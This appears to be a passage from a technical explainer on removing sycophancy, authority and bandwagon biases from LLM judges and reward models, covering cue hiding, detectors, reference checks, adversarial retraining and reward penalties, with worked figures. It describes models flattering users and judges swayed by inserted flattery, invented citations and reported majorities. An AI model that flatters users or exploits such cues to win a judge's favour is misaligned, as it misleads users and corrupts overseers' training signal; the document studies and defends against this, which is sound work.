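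## Ways to keep these biases out of the labels

### Hiding cues from the judge

A developer can prevent cues outside the conversation from biasing a judge by removing them before the judge reads the input. This means replacing the names of models and authors with neutral labels such as "Response 1", deleting vote counts, and hiding each judge's verdict from the other judges. It takes almost no effort and works however suggestible the judge is.

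Citations are harder to hide because they are part of the answer. Deleting every reference stops the judge from rewarding invented ones, but also from crediting real ones. A program could instead look up each reference and delete only those it can't find. That takes a search per reference, and it would still let through a real book that doesn't support the claim.

Developers can sometimes cut the user's opinion from what they show the judge. If a user pastes in a poem, asks for a review and adds that they love it, the developer can delete the last remark. The same goes for "I think the answer is C" after a multiple-choice question. But in the Great Wall example, one of the answers responds to the user's claim. Without that claim, the remark that nobody can see the wall from the Moon looks like a digression, and a judge could reasonably mark it down. Some messages, such as "Isn't modern art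 just lazy?", contain little besides the opinion. Other opinions work as instructions, since a user who dislikes free verse and asks for a poem has told the assistant what kind of poem to write. In a long conversation, the user's objections may run through several turns, and the later replies make no sense without them.

Where the developer can cut the user's opinion from a message, it makes sense to hide it only from the judge. The reward model can still train on the full message, paired with the label the judge gave after reading the shortened one. Its training data then includes many examples in which the user states a view that did not affect the label. A reward model trained only on shortened messages would have no such examples, and might behave unpredictably when real users state their views.

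### Warnings, reasoning and detectors

There is little evidence that telling a judge to ignore a cue works, though it is the simplest remedy when the cue has to stay in the prompt. Gemma apparently ranked sycophantic reviews higher even when its prompt included a constitution that discouraged them. In the CALM rerun, the newest language-model judges mostly ignored the assistants' names, as instructed, but they resisted reported majorities about as well without any warning.

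A developer can measure a warning's effect by having the judge label the same pairs with and without it. The user should be right in some of those pairs, because a judge told to disregard the user's opinion might start to oppose it.

Another option is to have the judge reason before it gives a verdict. Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of one judge, Qwen2.5-7B. One version first learned to give bare verdicts, the others learned to reason first by imitating a larger model's explanations, and all of them then went through the same reinforcement learning. Averaged over the twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench, the version that started from bare verdicts reversed 14.3% of its correct verdicts when the researchers added a cue. The versions that had imitated Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o reversed 14.1%, 12.1% and 10.8%. Learning to reason thus lowered the rate by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage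 points, depending on which model the judge had imitated, but it also makes every judgment longer and more expensive.

A developer can also have a second model search the judging prompt for cues. In CALM, the detectors found reported majorities in 92% to 100% of cases and invented authorities in 84%. The developer still needs to act on any cue found, for example by deleting it or sending the pair to a person, because Claude 3.5 could identify majority claims and followed them anyway.

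These hit rates don't show how many flags would be false alarms in ordinary data, where cues are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 pairs contained an invented reference, and the detector caught 84% of them but flagged 10% of the clean pairs, it would raise 42 correct flags and 95 false ones, and miss 8 invented references. Detecting agreement is even less useful by itself, because a model can easily tell that an answer agrees with the user, but the developer needs to know whether it should.

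### Checking the user's claim

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give their grader a reference on whether the user's claim is valid. Each claim gets one of seven labels, including valid, partially valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable, with a written justification. The grader also gets notes on how open the user seems to correction and how much harm a mistake could do. It uses all this to decide whether to flag an answer for inappropriate agreement.

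Their example of an invalid claim is that the Great Wall is visible from space. A grader with that reference should flag the caption that repeats the myth and pass the one that corrects it.

To validate the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 pairs of prompts and answers. The grader matched their majority label on 275, or 92%. It also matched the agreed judgments of five experts on 92.9% of 99 further items. The three researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on their labels, so the first figure measures how well the grader applies their definition, and outsiders might agree with the grader less. Both figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't isolate how much the reference contributed.

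Labelling preference data is different because the judge has to compare two answers. If the grader flags exactly one of them, the developer has a good reason to prefer the other. But in most of the human-labelled pairs described earlier, the grader flagged both answers or neither, so the developer can't use the flag to choose between them.

A reference answer can also be wrong. If a model writes it and repeats the user's mistake, the judge will confidently reward the wrong answer. Using a search or an expert would make such errors rarer but would make every label more expensive. Questions of advice, taste or values usually have no reference answer.

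### Asking again without the opinion

On matters of taste, a developer can check whether the user's opinion changed the answer. Gaebler and colleagues' rubric item for sycophancy has the grader remove the opinion from the prompt and compare the original review with a new one written without it. They first had the grader look for features such as praise, but replaced that version because training against surface features can discourage warranted praise without making a model's judgments more independent.

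Suppose a user says they love a poem, and a model then gives it 4 out of 5. If three fresh reviews without that remark give it 2, 3 and 2, the user's enthusiasm probably raised the rating. If they give it 4, 4 and 5, the model would have praised it anyway. A single fresh review would be weaker evidence because ratings vary between runs.

The method needs at least one extra answer for every answer it grades. It also needs access to the model that wrote the original, which rules out some stored datasets. It tests only whether the model is consistent, so a model that repeats the Great Wall myth with or without the user's prompting would pass despite being wrong.

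Editing the user's opinion out of a prompt can also go wrong. If the user gives a good argument along with the opinion, the model should take that argument into account, so the edited prompt has to keep the argument. This is hard when both are in the same sentence, as they often are.

### Training the judge to resist cues

The remedies described so far leave the judge unchanged, but Zhou and colleagues retrain it on answers written to mislead it. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer in a preference pair to include a cue, such as flattery or an invented reference, and the answer keeps its "rejected" label.

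For judges that write out their verdicts, they use reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict in the required format. For reward models, they use a contrastive loss, which compares the preferred answer with several rejected ones at once. In its basic form, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $y_l'$ for the rejected one with the cue, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)} + e^{r(x,y_l')}}$$

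If the three scores are 1, 0 and 2, the fraction is only 24%, so the loss is large. Lowering the flattering answer's score from 2 to 0 would raise the fraction to 58%. The table compares this training with training on ordinary preference data.

| Judge | Training data | Correct verdicts reversed by cues (%) | Accuracy without cues (%) | Accuracy with cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
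| Qwen2.5-7B, writes verdicts | Cues added | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Cues added | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Cues added | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the new data. Training on it with the usual pairwise loss cut the Qwen reward model's rate from 33.3% to 14.4%, while training on ordinary data with the contrastive loss cut it only to 30.4%.

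These rates are averages over all the biases that apply to each judge, so they don't show how much agreement, authority or bandwagon bias fell. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B reversed 27.6% of its correct verdicts in response to agreeable wording, 20.9% in response to citations, 31.0% in response to reported majorities, and 26.9% overall. Agreement makes up only 295 of the benchmark's 4,504 pairs, so even if its rate had stayed at 27.6%, it would have contributed less than 2 points to the final average of 10.8%. The reward models' averages exclude reported majorities.

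The last two columns of the table suggest that the training overcorrected the judges. A judge that ignored cues would be about equally accurate with and without them, but all three retrained judges were 5 to 7 points more accurate with the cues, which in this benchmark are usually attached to the worse answer. The judges seem to have learned to treat a cue as a sign of a bad answer. It is less likely that the rewriting made the pairs easier, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less accurate on them. Testing the retrained judges with the cue on the better answer would show which explanation is right.

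Retraining had mixed effects on the judges' general ability. On JudgeBench, one of four general tests of judges, the retrained judges lost between 2.6 and 4 points. On the other three, both reward models improved slightly and the judge that writes verdicts got slightly worse. Training that judge on equal numbers of cue pairs and ordinary pairs, instead of one cue pair for every four ordinary ones, lowered its RewardBench score from 79.7% to 75.2% and did not reduce its bias.

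Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models in a similar way. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and mixed the new pairs with ordinary ones. Averaged over five features, the share of pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, entirely because of improvements on vagueness, jargon and length. For sycophancy, the share rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

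They attribute the rise to overcorrection. The reward models already chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, and the training pushed them further in that direction. A rise of 3.8 points amounts to only about three of the 85 pairs for each model, and the human votes on those pairs were close to random, so the rise may be noise. The warning still holds, because a developer who looked only at the average would have corrected for a bias these models didn't have.

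In both studies, the added cues always went on the rejected answer, so the judge could do well in training just by penalizing them. A developer could add praise or references to preferred answers as often as to rejected ones, so that these cues don't predict the label. For agreement with a user's claims, the data would need to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

### Removing agreement from inside a reward model

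Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement bias without any retraining. A reward model turns each conversation into a long list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score from it. They collected these lists for replies that agreed with a user's suggested answer and for replies that disagreed. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that should represent agreement. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along it:

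$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

This method needs only about 500 to 1,200 labelled examples, and the developer can apply it to a finished reward model. It worked well for a bias against answers that express uncertainty, but much worse for agreement bias. The table gives some of the agreement results, with the cave rate for users' wrong suggestions and the help rate for their right ones.

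| Reward model | Questions | Cave rate, before → after (%) | Help rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | GSM8K-MC | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | MMLU | 50.0 → 36.2 | 82.6 → 37.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | BIG-bench | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | MMLU | 21.9 → 19.4 | 45.2 → 38.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | PlausibleQA | 11.7 → 11.0 | 27.3 → 22.7 |

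The cave rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, and rose in the other 3. It fell by about 6 points on average, while the help rate fell by 24. On school mathematics, the Allen Institute's model got worse on both measures.

Whether removing the direction improves the labels depends again on how often users are right. Suppose, as before, that the Allen Institute's model gets 80% of MMLU questions right unaided. If users suggest the right answer a fraction $p$ of the time, removing the direction prevents errors in $0.80 \times (0.500 - 0.362) \times (1-p)$ of all verdicts and introduces errors in $0.20 \times (0.826 - 0.372) \times p$. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.55. Above that, removing the direction makes the labels worse, even though it cuts the cave rate by 14 points.

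A further test suggests why the method fails. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at telling long answers from short ones, but between 0.49 and 0.77 at telling agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement similarly, so removing one also removes the other.

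### Penalties and fixed signs in the reward

Gaebler and colleagues correct the reward and leave the judge unchanged. Each rubric item has its own weight in the reward, so they could give sycophancy a penalty in place of the positive weight it had received from Gemma's rankings.

They tested penalties of different strengths on all three of their models. For each prompt, they picked the candidate review with the highest reward, then fine-tuned the model to imitate the chosen reviews. They then measured the gap between a model's average rating of a text when the user likes it and when the user dislikes it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap in all three models. Although the training used only poems and mathematical solutions, the gap also shrank for arguments. With the stronger penalties, it was smaller than in any of the existing models they compared.

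Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes. If it gives an independent review a higher sycophancy score than a flattering one, a heavier penalty only favours the flattering review more strongly. Averaging several grading passes would reduce these mistakes but multiply the amount of grading.

A developer who doesn't want to inspect every weight can fix the signs in advance. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The judge's rankings then determined only the size of each weight. The results were similar. A fixed sign is a weaker safeguard than a penalty, though, because it allows a weight of zero, in which case sycophancy has no effect on the reward. The judge's preference for agreement could also still affect the weight of a related item, such as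 warmth.

Using a rubric can keep some biases out of the reward. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour stereotypically male or female job recommendations. Models trained with conventional reward models picked up the bias, while models trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but it had no item for which sex the answer favoured, so the reward could not learn the stereotype directly. The researchers did not test whether a rubric with no item for references would limit authority bias in the same way. It might, unless another item, such as thoroughness, tends to score higher when an answer cites something.

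All these results come from choosing among a fixed set of candidate answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy would write new answers in response to the reward and could learn forms of flattery that the grader does not detect.

### When a judge marks down warranted agreement

A judge that tends to contradict users would do well on any test in which the user is always wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault, called inappropriate pushback. Their flag for inappropriate agreement doesn't cover this fault, so a developer who trained against that flag alone would never penalise it. They also rate the harm of each mistake separately, since talking a patient out of a correct medical decision can be as serious as endorsing a bad one.

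To test for this failure, a developer can write two versions of a user message for each of a set of factual questions, one stating the right answer and the other a wrong one. For each version, the judge compares a response that agrees with the user to one that disagrees. Both responses need the same tone and length, or a judge that penalizes gushing could appear to penalize agreement.

Testing a debiased judge only on cases where the user is wrong can hide a rise in its overall error rate. Suppose a judge picks the answer that agrees with the user 95% of the time when the user is right and 30% of the time when the user is wrong, and debiasing lowers these rates to 70% and 10%. Errors on mistaken users fall by two thirds, but if users are right 80% of the time, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 26%. The debiased judge makes fewer errors overall only if users are right less than about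 44% of the time. It is also slightly worse at telling right users from wrong ones, because the gap between its two rates has shrunk from 65 points to 60.

In the equivalent test for citations, the developer adds real references to the better answer and checks whether the judge still picks it. For matters of taste, the developer can ask the judge to choose between a kind and a harsh review of the same poem, and vary whether the user likes the poem, dislikes it or gives no opinion. An overcorrected judge will choose the harsh review more often when the user likes the poem than when the user gives no opinion.
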